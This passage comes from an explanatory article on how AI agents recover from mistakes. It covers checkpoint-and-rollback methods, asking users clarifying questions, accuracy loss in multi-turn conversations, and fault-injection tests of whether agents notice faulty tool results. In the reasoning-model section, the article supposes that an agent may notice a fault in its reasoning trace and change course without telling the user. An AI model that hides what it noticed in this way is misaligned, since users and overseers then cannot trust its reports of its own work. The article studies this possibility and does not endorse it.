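In a separate test, Mazaheri followed a correct plan for about a third of its length, made one random wrong move and then had the model take over. He did this 550 times, giving the model different kinds of help. The figures are the percentages of errors from which the model recovered.

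| What the model received | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The state after the wrong move | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus the error message | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| The last valid state and the wrong move | 83.1 | 40.4 |
| REPoT's repair prompt | 80.7 | 59.6 |
| The same information, with a new plan from the start | 82.4 | 94.5 |

With Gemini, REPoT recovered from 80.7% of the errors, compared with 20.7% when the model received only the error message and the state after the wrong move. But starting over with the checkpoint's information worked at least as well, and with GPT-5.4 mini it worked far better. Mazaheri concludes that the trusted information matters more than the point at which the model resumes. That information is not always enough, however. In another condition, a controller kept the last valid state and accepted or rejected one proposed move at a time,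 and it recovered from only 13.1% of errors with one model and 4.5% with the other. This contradicts the abstract's claim that every method with checkpoint information recovered from at least 30% with GPT-5.4 mini and more than 70% with Gemini.

REPoT needs a simulator that can detect where a plan goes wrong. An airline could simulate the flight change, but every step of the plan for 8 July is legal, so the simulator would verify all of it.

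### AgentRewind: restoring context and files together

A wrong move in a simulator does no damage. AgentRewind is for agents that have already changed real files, and it works like this:

1. Before each model call, the system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and its working folder.
2. The agent has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints and what happened after each. The other returns to the checkpoint the agent selects.
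3. To go back, the agent has to write a note about the failed attempt, such as which assumption proved wrong and what to try instead.
4. The system stops the run, restores the files and the context, and adds the new note and any earlier ones to the context.
5. The agent continues from there. The system takes the earlier replies and tool results from its log, so it does not repeat any tool calls.

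Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order, which the agent cannot see in advance. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement that the work fails. The run ends when the work meets every requirement or five submissions in a row fail at the same one. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

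| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Continue, with a second model that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| Restart, with a record of earlier failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

AgentRewind performed best with both models, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarting was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came on tasks that normally take long runs. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhuang and colleagues did not design. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of the tasks there, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting.

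They also took 50 runs in which the agent had continued and failed, and started two new attempts from each, both with a prompt to try a different approach. The agents rescued 8% of the runs in the attempts where they could only continue, and 30% in those where they could also go back.

In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and then build a catalog of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. Under all three strategies compared, the agent could repair the library but had trouble with the catalog. When it continued without going back, it ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. It later created new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Restarting restored the originals but discarded the repaired library each time, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With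 AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, then returned to the point just before it ran the catalog program. This restored the original files and kept the repaired library, and the agent finished the task.

To test whether the parts have to match, Zhuang and colleagues removed one component at a time, using GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
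| No rollback at all | 62.2% |
| Restores both, but carries no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the context was much worse than not rolling back at all. The agent lost its record of what it had done, but the changed files stayed in place, as with the airline agent that finds 8 July already stored. Restoring only the files, which Cline offers as an option, was barely better than not rolling back.

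The test conditions were favorable. The runs had no limit on steps or tokens, and AgentRewind kept improving after the other strategies had leveled off, so a tight budget would probably shrink its lead. The agents also received an accurate report whenever a submission failed, so they had to decide how far to go back but did not have to discover that something was wrong. The airline's agent would receive no such report about 8 July. AgentRewind also restores only the working folder, so it cannot undo a request already sent to an outside service.

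### Rollback-Induced Reflection: when, where and what to keep

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back and how far. Yu and colleagues' method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, gives these decisions to separate prompts, all of which use the same model as the agent:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint before every action.
2. A reviewer reads the run whenever the agent asks for a rollback, and also at intervals, in case the agent hasn't noticed a problem. It sees signs of trouble such as repeated actions or actions without effect, and it can refuse the agent's request.
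3. If the reviewer lets the run continue, it decides how soon to look again.
4. If it orders a rollback, a selector first narrows the run down to the steps that probably contain the cause. It then compares the checkpoints in that range and picks one.
5. Another prompt extracts lessons from the steps that the system is about to discard. The harness restores the environment and the context and gives the agent the updated lessons.

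The reviewer sets the next interval with an urgency ρ between 0 and 1. The number of steps until the next review is

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 0.75 leads to a review after 5 steps.

The selector aims for the latest checkpoint in the range that no longer contains the cause of the failure. If l and u are the ends of the range and C_i is the checkpoint just before step i, the restore point is

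r* = max { i between l and u : C_i avoids the cause }

For the misread date, this seems to mean the checkpoint just before step 3, where the agent noted 8 July, unless the agent had already settled on July in its reasoning when it read the request at step 1. In that case, the checkpoint still contains the error. In practice, a language model has to determine which checkpoints don't contain the cause of the error.

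The lessons cover the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reason the last attempt failed. They leave out the agent's current state because the rollback changes it. An airline agent could keep the fact that a certain fare includes a bag, but not that it has selected a flight.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with five others on ALFWorld, GAIA and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. It had the highest average success rate with all three models tested, beating the next-best method by 3.0 to 6.6 points. With DeepSeek-V3, the next-best method was an ordinary agent with no recovery, which averaged 62.9%. The four other recovery methods, including Reflexion and Self-Refine, scored between 47.7% and 58.1%. Recovery can evidently do more harm than good when the method is a poor fit for the model or task.

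The ablations used 271 ScienceWorld tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no recovery | 31.4 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Lessons without rollback | 34.0 | 70.5 | 75.6 |
| Rollback without lessons for the agent | 35.4 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Always restart from the beginning | 35.8 | – | 71.6 |
| Choose the restore point in one pass | 36.2 | – | 72.0 |
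| Review only when the agent asks | 34.3 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Both kinds of review, at fixed intervals | 36.9 | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Full method | 36.7 | 76.8 | 79.7 |

With DeepSeek-V3, restarting and one-pass selection also did worse than the full method. With Qwen3-14B, most of the differences between versions are only a handful of tasks, so the results for the two stronger models are more informative. Both did better with rollback and lessons together than with either alone. Adding rollback to lessons gained 6.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.1 for Qwen3.8-27B.

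For DeepSeek-V3, reviewing at fixed intervals led to more reviews and rollbacks than reviewing at adjustable ones, but a lower success rate. Too many rollbacks cut off attempts that might have worked.

The full method used about one rollback per ScienceWorld task. With DeepSeek-V3, it needed about 10 extra model calls and 42 steps per task, compared with 8 extra calls and 37 steps for lessons without rollback. Where no saved copy was available, Yu and colleagues restored ScienceWorld by resetting it and replaying the agent's actions, which would not be possible on a live booking site.

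### Other ways to trigger a rollback

The three systems differ in how they decide whether to roll back and which state to restore. In REPoT, the simulator triggers the rollback and the first illegal move determines the restore point. In AgentRewind, the agent makes both decisions. In Rollback-Induced Reflection, the agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer decides whether to grant it and a selector picks the checkpoint.

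GA-Rollback, from 2025, can roll back without a request from the agent. According to Yu and colleagues, it inspects the run periodically and returns to an earlier state when it finds an unreliable step. In their tests, it made about three rollbacks per ScienceWorld task, three times as many as their own method, and with DeepSeek-V3 it scored well below the ordinary agent. However, GA-Rollback's developers might have tuned it better than Yu and colleagues did.

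BacktrackAgent, also from 2025, rolls back agents that operate graphical interfaces when its error detector finds a mistake. WebRollback only lets an agent return to an earlier point in its browser navigation. DART is the most focused on the choice of restore point and allows only those that make sense for the task. Zhuang and colleagues note that this requires a task with explicit control flow and defined recovery boundaries, which open-ended work often lacks.

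### Choosing the restore point

The system has to return to a point before the error, but going back too far discards good work. The first visible symptom is a poor guide to the right point, because in Zhao and colleagues' command-line runs it often appeared long after the decisive error. Going back a few steps from the symptom would often leave the error in place. *Locating Hidden Failures* showed that asking a general-purpose model to find the error is also unreliable.

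One of Yu and colleagues' failed runs shows what can happen when early rollbacks don't go back far enough. An agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it picked up a hand towel by mistake. It could hold only one object, so every attempt to pick up the cloth failed, and the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The first two rollbacks went to a point just after the agent had taken the towel, because the selector counted taking it as progress. The fourth went back to the beginning, but by then the lessons described the cloth as impossible to pick up, so the agent took the towel again. It ran out of its 100 steps after nine rollbacks.

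Going back too far adds risk more gradually. An agent with a 2% error rate per step that repeats 20 correct steps has a 33% chance of making at least one new error. If it repeats only two or three, the chance is 4% to 6%. So when it is unclear which of several neighboring steps contains the error, it is usually better to return to the earliest, provided the steps are safe to repeat.

How well complete restarts work depends on the task. In Mazaheri's test with injected errors, both models recovered more often with a new plan from the start than with REPoT's repair, and starting over took little work because the model only had to write a new list of moves. In ScienceWorld, where the agent had at most 100 steps, Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it always restarted (71.6%) than when it never rolled back (75.6%). Choosing the restore point in one pass was almost as bad, at 72.0%. A poorly chosen restore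 point can therefore cancel the benefit of having checkpoints.

Yu and colleagues prove that the best controller that can choose any restore point does at least as well as the best one that can only restart, because the first can always choose to restart. The proof doesn't show that a language model will choose restore points well.

Even a well-chosen restore point helps only if the agent then does something different. In another of Yu and colleagues' runs, an agent had to make red paper. It read the recipe (mix paper and red paint) 13 times, rolled back 14 times and tried 39 ways of referring to the paper, but it never used the "mix" command. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. If the airline's agent goes back to step 1, it will find the same "7/8" in the message, and it may well choose 8 July again unless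 it has a note about the other reading.

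## The case for repairing the conversation with the user

The airline's agent can reread the message, consult a second model or roll back, but "7/8" will still be ambiguous. A British phone number would make August more likely, but only the customer knows for certain which month she meant, and she can answer in one word.

Users often leave out details they know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people had to pass on a complete set of instructions through a chat window. They gave every detail only 34% of the time.

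An agent can correct some misreadings without the user's help. If she writes "not before 6 p.m." and the agent records a departure time before 6, rereading her message is enough to find the mistake. The agent needs her help when her message fits more than one reading, omits a requirement or no longer reflects what she wants.

### How people repair a misunderstanding

Linguists call fixing such trouble "repair". In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks distinguished who notices the trouble from who fixes it. Speakers mostly correct themselves. A listener who notices a problem usually prompts the speaker to correct it, with a question such as "Which Friday?"

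Sometimes the listener misunderstands without noticing, and the speaker can discover it from the reply and say, "No, I meant the other one." In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe how people look for evidence that the other person has understood them well enough for the purpose at hand. A nod may be enough for gossip, but people often repeat a phone number back digit by digit.

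The airline's agent gave its customer very little evidence of this kind. Its message at step 7 left out the date, so her agreement didn't confirm the date, but the agent proceeded as if it had.

### Guess, show or ask

Engineers faced the same problem with telephone systems that often misrecognized what callers said. Dan Bohus's doctoral thesis, *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (2007), distinguishes misunderstandings, where the system accepts a wrong value, from non-understandings, where it gets no usable interpretation. The system can detect a non-understanding and then ask the caller to repeat or rephrase, give examples of what to say, or move on to a different question.

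Misunderstandings are harder because the system has to estimate how likely its interpretation is to be right. A speech recognizer supplies an initial confidence score, and Bohus trained models to update that score using the caller's next response. The system can then accept the value, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say Friday?") or confirm it implicitly by including it in the next question ("What time on Friday?").

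The choice depends on what a question costs compared with a wrong guess. Let p be the probability that the system's reading is right, A the cost of asking and W the cost of acting on a wrong reading. If the user always answers correctly, asking is better when

A < (1 − p)W, or p < 1 − A/W

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to asking the airline's customer a question, 2 to repeating the flight search, and 40 to booking a ticket for the wrong day. The agent should then ask whenever it is less than 97.5% sure of the date. If a mistake would only mean repeating the search, the threshold would be 50%.

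The agent could also show the date in its message and rely on her to object. The table gives the expected cost of each option, assuming that showing the date is free.

| Option | Agent 70% likely to be right | Agent 99% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without showing the date | 12.0 | 0.40 |
| Show the date; she notices 60% of errors | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| Show the date; she notices 97% of errors | 0.9 | 0.03 |
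| Ask which date she means | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Showing the date is always better than guessing silently. But when the agent is only 70% likely to be right, showing the date is better than asking only if the user would notice more than about 96% of errors. The agent's estimate of its chance of being right also has to be accurate. An agent that is right 70% of the time but estimates 99% will skip a question that would have saved 11 units.

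### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In many conversations, the user starts with a general request and adds requirements as she goes. No single phrase is ambiguous, but the model has to fit the requirements together. Laban and colleagues tested whether models can do this as well as they follow complete instructions.

One of their examples is a word problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The answer is 5 hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long until the boy is ready, then adds the other facts one at a time. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers too early will probably say 3 hours.

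The researchers prepared 600 instructions in this way:

1. GPT-4o divided each instruction into segments and rewrote them as short messages. The opening message stated the overall goal, and the others could follow in any order.
2. A model attempted the original instruction, a list of all the pieces, and the same list in shuffled order. The researchers kept an instruction only if performance on both lists was at least 80% of performance on the original.
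3. They reviewed and edited the pieces by hand.

In each conversation, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the tested model's last reply. The conversation ended when the model gave a right answer or the pieces ran out. The model's best attempt counted, which gave it an advantage over the single-message tests, which allowed only one attempt.

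The 15 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and included two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment ran every combination of model, instruction and format ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows results on the six tasks for two of the strongest models. Captions and summaries are scored on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

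| Task | GPT-4.1: original | List | Piece by piece | Gemini 2.5 Pro: original | List | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Grade-school math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
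| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores averaged 39% lower than with the original instruction. Models kept 95% of their original performance with the list format, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The reasoning models did no better than the others. In a seventh task, translation, the two models tested showed no drop in scores, because each new message only added sentences to translate and left the earlier work intact.

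Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They measured ability as aptitude, the 90th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the model's best case. They measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's best case fell from 82 to 71, while its worst case fell from 68 to 24.

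With right-or-wrong scoring, this means that a model often solved an instruction in one conversation and failed the same instruction in the next. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero barely helped. An early difference of a single token could change the rest of the conversation.

### Answering too soon

The most likely cause is that models answer before they have the facts. On the code and math tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation. The average rose steadily with later first attempts, reaching 64.4 when models waited until the last fifth. Nobody controlled when the models answered, so some of this difference may come from the problems themselves. But all 15 models scored higher when they first attempted an answer midway through the conversation than when they did so in the first fifth.

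A model that answers early fills the gaps with assumptions, and its later answers tend to keep them. Final answers in the piece-by-piece conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions, depending on the task. Correct programs were also longer, by 27%. Models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and only 8% to documents from the second or third. Self-conditioning may add to the problem, since the context accumulates the model's own wrong answers.

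Laban and colleagues then tested two ways of repeating the user's requirements. In one, every message restated everything the user had said so far. In the other, a final message restated all the requirements after the conversation had failed. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on four tasks.

| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
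| List | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier requirements repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| All requirements restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repetition in every message recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The final restatement recovered about half, with some help from a statement in the same message that the model's earlier answers were wrong (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*).

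GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the piece-by-piece conversations, and the final restatement rescued 17.5 percentage points of that, or 43% of the failures. When GPT-4o received the same requirements as a list in a fresh conversation, it failed only 9.1% of the time. Starting over would have rescued at least 78% of the failures, even if every fresh-conversation failure was on an instruction where the longer conversation had also failed. So the old conversation seems to do harm even when it contains every requirement and indicates that the earlier answers were wrong.

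### Has the gap narrowed?

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The article's text gives averages rather than scores for each model, so it doesn't show which models improved.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) gave nine newer models a harder test. The simulated user added two details, changed two earlier ones and switched to a related task twice, ending with the original benchmark problem. Only the final answer counted. The table shows accuracy with the complete instruction before the arrow and accuracy at the end of the conversation after it.

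| Model | Math | Database queries | Web research | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

Three other models, including GPT 5.1, dropped to zero on the software bugs. Tack and colleagues report that several agents used up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching through files, so these zeros are weak evidence of how well the models understood the user.

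Both studies took their math problems from GSM8K. The average relative loss on math was 31% for the 15 models from 2025 (23% to 29% for the three strongest) and 19% for the nine from 2026. The newer models lost less in a conversation that was harder in most respects, which suggests progress. But a gap remains when a model solves 99% of grade-school problems and misses a fifth of them after six changes.

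On MultiChallenge, another test of long conversations, Scale Labs reports a top score of 65.67, by Gemini 3 Pro. The highest score on tasks that require repeated edits to the same text was 57.50. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but they don't measure the gap between single-message and long-conversation performance, because the test has no single-message versions of the same tasks.

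### Locating the misread turn

Restating everything treats all earlier turns alike. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini and colleagues try to find the turn that the assistant misread. Their method, Loci, treats each exchange as an update that rules out some of the things the user might want. When the user rejects a proposal, at least one update must have ruled out the right answer, but the assistant can't tell which one from the rejection alone.

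Loci considers every remaining candidate and works out which updates would have to be wrong if that candidate were the right one. Let ρ be the assumed reliability of an update. In the simplest version, a candidate's weight is a product with a factor of ρ for each update it fits and 1 − ρ for each update it violates. The probability that update i is wrong is then

c_i = (total weight of the candidates that update i rules out) / (total weight of all candidates)

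Suppose the airline's agent has noted three requirements: 8 July, departure after 6 p.m. and no stops. It proposes a flight that meets all three, and the customer rejects it. Four candidates remain. With ρ = 0.9, their weights are as follows:

| Flight | Updates it violates | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, 7 p.m., nonstop | Date | 0.081 |
| 7 August, 9 p.m., nonstop | Date | 0.081 |
| 7 August, 8 p.m., one stop | Date, stops | 0.009 |
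| 8 July, 10 a.m., nonstop | Time | 0.081 |

The date has a 68% chance of being wrong, the departure time 32%, and the nonstop requirement 4%. These add up to more than 100% because one flight violates two updates.

A separate controller then decides what to do about the most suspicious update. It keeps the update if its probability is low, deletes it without asking if the probability is high, and asks the user to confirm if the probability is in between. With limits of 20% and 80%, chosen here for illustration, it would ask the customer about the date. This applies Bohus's trade-off to one particular turn after a failure.

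Morosini and colleagues tested Loci mainly on Twenty Questions, where an assistant identifies a hidden item through yes-or-no questions. In the controlled version, they corrupted updates with a probability of 10% to 50%. In the free-form version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions, interpreted the answers and also played the user, so mistakes arose naturally. A third test used 200 bird species, and a fourth used MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as finding a cheap hotel. They measured the average number of extra interactions before the assistant reached the right answer.

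| Repair after a failure | Controlled | Birds | Free-form | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 | 3.17 |
| Ask about updates, latest first | 13.8 | 25.8 | 20.2 | 3.54 |
| Loci, always asks | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 | – |
| Loci, always deletes | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 | – |
| Loci, keeps, asks or deletes | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 | 2.63 |

The main comparison does not include a version in which the assistant keeps all its updates and continues. That version could not succeed in this setup, because the assistant proposes only candidates that fit every update, and one update rules out the right answer.

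Restarting does badly because the assistant has to ask everything again and can misread the new answers too. In the controlled test, restarting took 16.4 interactions at a 10% error rate and 122.0 at 50%, while Loci took 6.3 and 14.8. In MultiWOZ, where a single question recovers a lost requirement, restarting was the best alternative to Loci.

The researchers also had Llama rank its own updates by how likely they were to need repair. Under the same rule of always asking, Loci needed 41% fewer interactions than Llama. This supports their case for a separate controller, although the 8-billion-parameter Llama is a weak baseline.

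Loci works only if the user's goal stays fixed and appears in a finite list of candidates. A list built from the agent's search for 8 July would contain no August flights, so Loci would never check the date. The simulated users also answered every confirmation question correctly.

### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | What happens to the misreading | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | The answer can prevent or correct it | Answer |
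| Restate the task in the same conversation | It stays in the context, next to the correct version | Repeat the requirements, unless the harness does it |
| Edit or delete an earlier turn | It disappears, if the edit hits the right turn | Find the turn, unless a method such as Loci does |
| Start a new conversation | It disappears with everything else | Provide all requirements again |

Asking the user is the only one of the four approaches that obtains information nobody has written down yet. It works best early, before the model has built an answer on an assumption.

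Restating is convenient because a harness can do it automatically, but it is the weakest remedy in the experiments. Repeating "7/8" would not make the date any clearer.

Editing is precise but depends on finding where the error began. When Loci always deleted the suspect update on the bird task, it also threw out good information, so it needed about ten times as many interactions as when it asked first. If the customer can see that the problem began with her own message, she can change "7/8" to "7 August" and have the model continue from there.

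Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation, while Morosini and colleagues found this the least efficient option in most tests. The difference comes from how the new conversation gets the user's requirements. In the list format, it began with all of them in one message, but in Twenty Questions the assistant had to ask for them again one by one. Starting again is therefore a good remedy for a user who can write out everything she wants.

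If she can't, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate what she has told it and pasting the result into a new chat. A model that has misread the date may write "8 July" in that summary, where she would at least have a chance to see it.

### The burden on the user

One objection to asking is that people tire of questions, and none of these experiments measured that. Laban and colleagues' simulated user never gives up in frustration, and the Loci tests penalize the tenth question no more than the first. If annoyance raised the penalty for asking the airline's customer a question from 1 unit to 5, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 87.5%, instead of 97.5%, so it should still ask about a date it is 70% sure of.

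So far, models have tended to ask too few questions. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. Instructions alone don't change this much. When Laban and colleagues told the models that the conversation would probably involve several turns and incomplete requests, performance rose by only about 1%.

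Training works better. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five older open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, whose math scores had dropped by at least 31% in piece-by-piece conversations. They first taught the models to wait or ask for the missing detail, which made them hold back too often. They then trained each model's final answer in the conversation to match its own predictions with the complete list. This recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on math and used up to 33% fewer tokens, so asking more need not make conversations longer.

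Models also have to recognize when they need to ask a question. In another study that Laban and colleagues cite, extra information from the user helped agents fix software issues, but the agents struggled to tell which instructions were ambiguous. An agent that is certain "7/8" means 8 July, for example, has no reason to ask whether the user meant 7 August.

The other objection is that users may not notice the error. Loci starts only after a rejection, and the simulated customers in Kim and colleagues' tests of ReIn were set up to complain. People catch many errors when they can see the relevant output, as with the silent failures in the commercial agent system, but the airline's customer never saw the date. Asking "Do you mean 7 August or 8 July?" before step 8 shows her both readings while her old seat is still booked, so she doesn't have to spot the mistake herself.

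## Do agents notice when something has gone wrong?

An agent that assumes 8 July is correct has no reason to ask the customer, return to a checkpoint or reread her message. Self-correction works only if the agent notices the problem, so an external checker is most useful where the agent doesn't. Wang and colleagues' failed runs suggest that agents often don't use contrary evidence. Fault injection can show how often agents catch a fault, which failed runs alone can't.

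### Four faults in 24 tasks

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. The tasks involve simulated services such as a file system, a trading platform and travel booking. Each run contained either one of four faults or no fault.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message that the call took too long | Explicit |
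| Missing tool | A message that the tool is unavailable | Explicit |
| Schema drift | An error message rejecting an argument, as if a parameter had a new name | Explicit |
| Corruption | A normal-looking result with, for example, a number off by 20% to 60% or an item missing from a list | Silent |

Corruption changed only what the agent saw, while the data in the service stayed correct.

Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and a counterpart that answers without a reasoning phase: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the two versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted every task twice under each of the five conditions. The Claude pair then repeated everything with an extra instruction, for a total of 1,920 runs. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

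A language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was given one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 runs that both coded.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
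| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reacted to explicit faults in 91.3% of runs overall. The three explicit faults call for different responses, yet agents detected them at almost identical rates, so agents seem to react to the error message itself. Timing doesn't explain why agents detected corruption less often, because timeouts and corruption both typically occurred at the second step.

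The 26.8% in the first row are false alarms, because the call had succeeded in those runs. If agents raise false alarms at this rate whatever the result, then the wrong value prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining runs, compared with 88% for an error message.

An agent can catch a corrupted value only by comparing it with something else, such as a fuel level with the size of the tank. Some of the wrong values probably contradicted nothing the agent had seen, so even a perfect agent might not have caught them all.

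### Why most faults left the outcome unchanged

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the services in exactly the state that the same model had produced on the same task without a fault. This avoids blaming a fault for tasks the model can't do anyway. But even without faults, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 41.7% for three of the models to 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking. A match rate of about 60% after a fault is therefore close to the rate without one.

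Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. Kraishan attributes this to retries being unable to bring back a lost tool. However, Kraishan also writes that later calls behaved normally after each fault, so it is unclear whether the tool stayed unavailable for the rest of the run.

The result for corruption is less reassuring than it looks, because the score covers only the state of the services. If a flight search returns the wrong fare, an agent that books the right flight but quotes the customer the wrong price would still be counted as having recovered.

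For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much noticing helps. Agents recovered in 55.6% of runs where they noticed a problem and 55.7% where they didn't, but this comparison is misleading because corruption is the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from by this measure. Within each kind of fault, noticing was associated with somewhat better recovery (about 1.5 times the odds). When Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, the association was weaker and could be due to chance.

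### Reasoning models noticed less and changed course more

The table compares each reasoning model with its sibling on the same tasks and faults. The figures are differences in percentage points, and a negative number means the reasoning model scored lower.

| Outcome | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen | All 450 pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the fault | −6.2 | −4.0 | −16.6 | −9.3 |
| Changed its next action | +4.3 | +8.7 | +17.8 | +10.4 |
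| Recovered | −1.9 | −3.2 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

When the pairs are pooled, the differences in noticing and in changes of plan are too large to be chance, but the difference in recovery could be. Qwen accounts for much of the pattern. It is the only family with a reliable difference in changes of plan, and Claude's difference in noticing disappears in one of the two analyses.

Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model come up with another action more than it helps the model check a value. A simpler possibility is that a reasoning model notices the problem in its reasoning trace and changes its plan without telling the user. An agent that does this counts as having missed the fault, which would produce this pattern.

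Three pairs of small or older models can't establish a general rule about reasoning. The models also had only 2,048 tokens for reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness never ran them. Still, the results give no reason to expect a reasoning model to be safer when tools fail.

### Telling the agent to check

The extra instruction for the Claude pair was to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result matched what the agent expected. It had almost no effect. Detection rose by 0.6 points without thinking and 2.5 points with thinking, both well within what chance could produce. Detection of corruption alone fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

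*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, the wrong sign or the wrong order of magnitude, and the models often copied it. When the models reasoned step by step, adding a warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and a request to verify the output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4, which had relied on the calculator less, went from 86% to 89%.

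Kraishan points out that these models had a single output to judge, while an agent has to spot a problem in the middle of a task. Noticing an error probably also depends on what the model can compare the output with, since it can redo a sum but can't work out a bank balance or a fare for itself. The second half of *Tools Fail* supports this. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the output of a simulated household robot's vision and planning programs, which made natural mistakes. When the models reasoned first, the warning changed their scores by no more than two points.

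Warnings can also lead models to reject correct results. Sun and colleagues asked models to accept or reject calculator answers, half of which were right, and the smaller models rejected many of the right ones when warned.

### ToolMaze: silent faults that block the task

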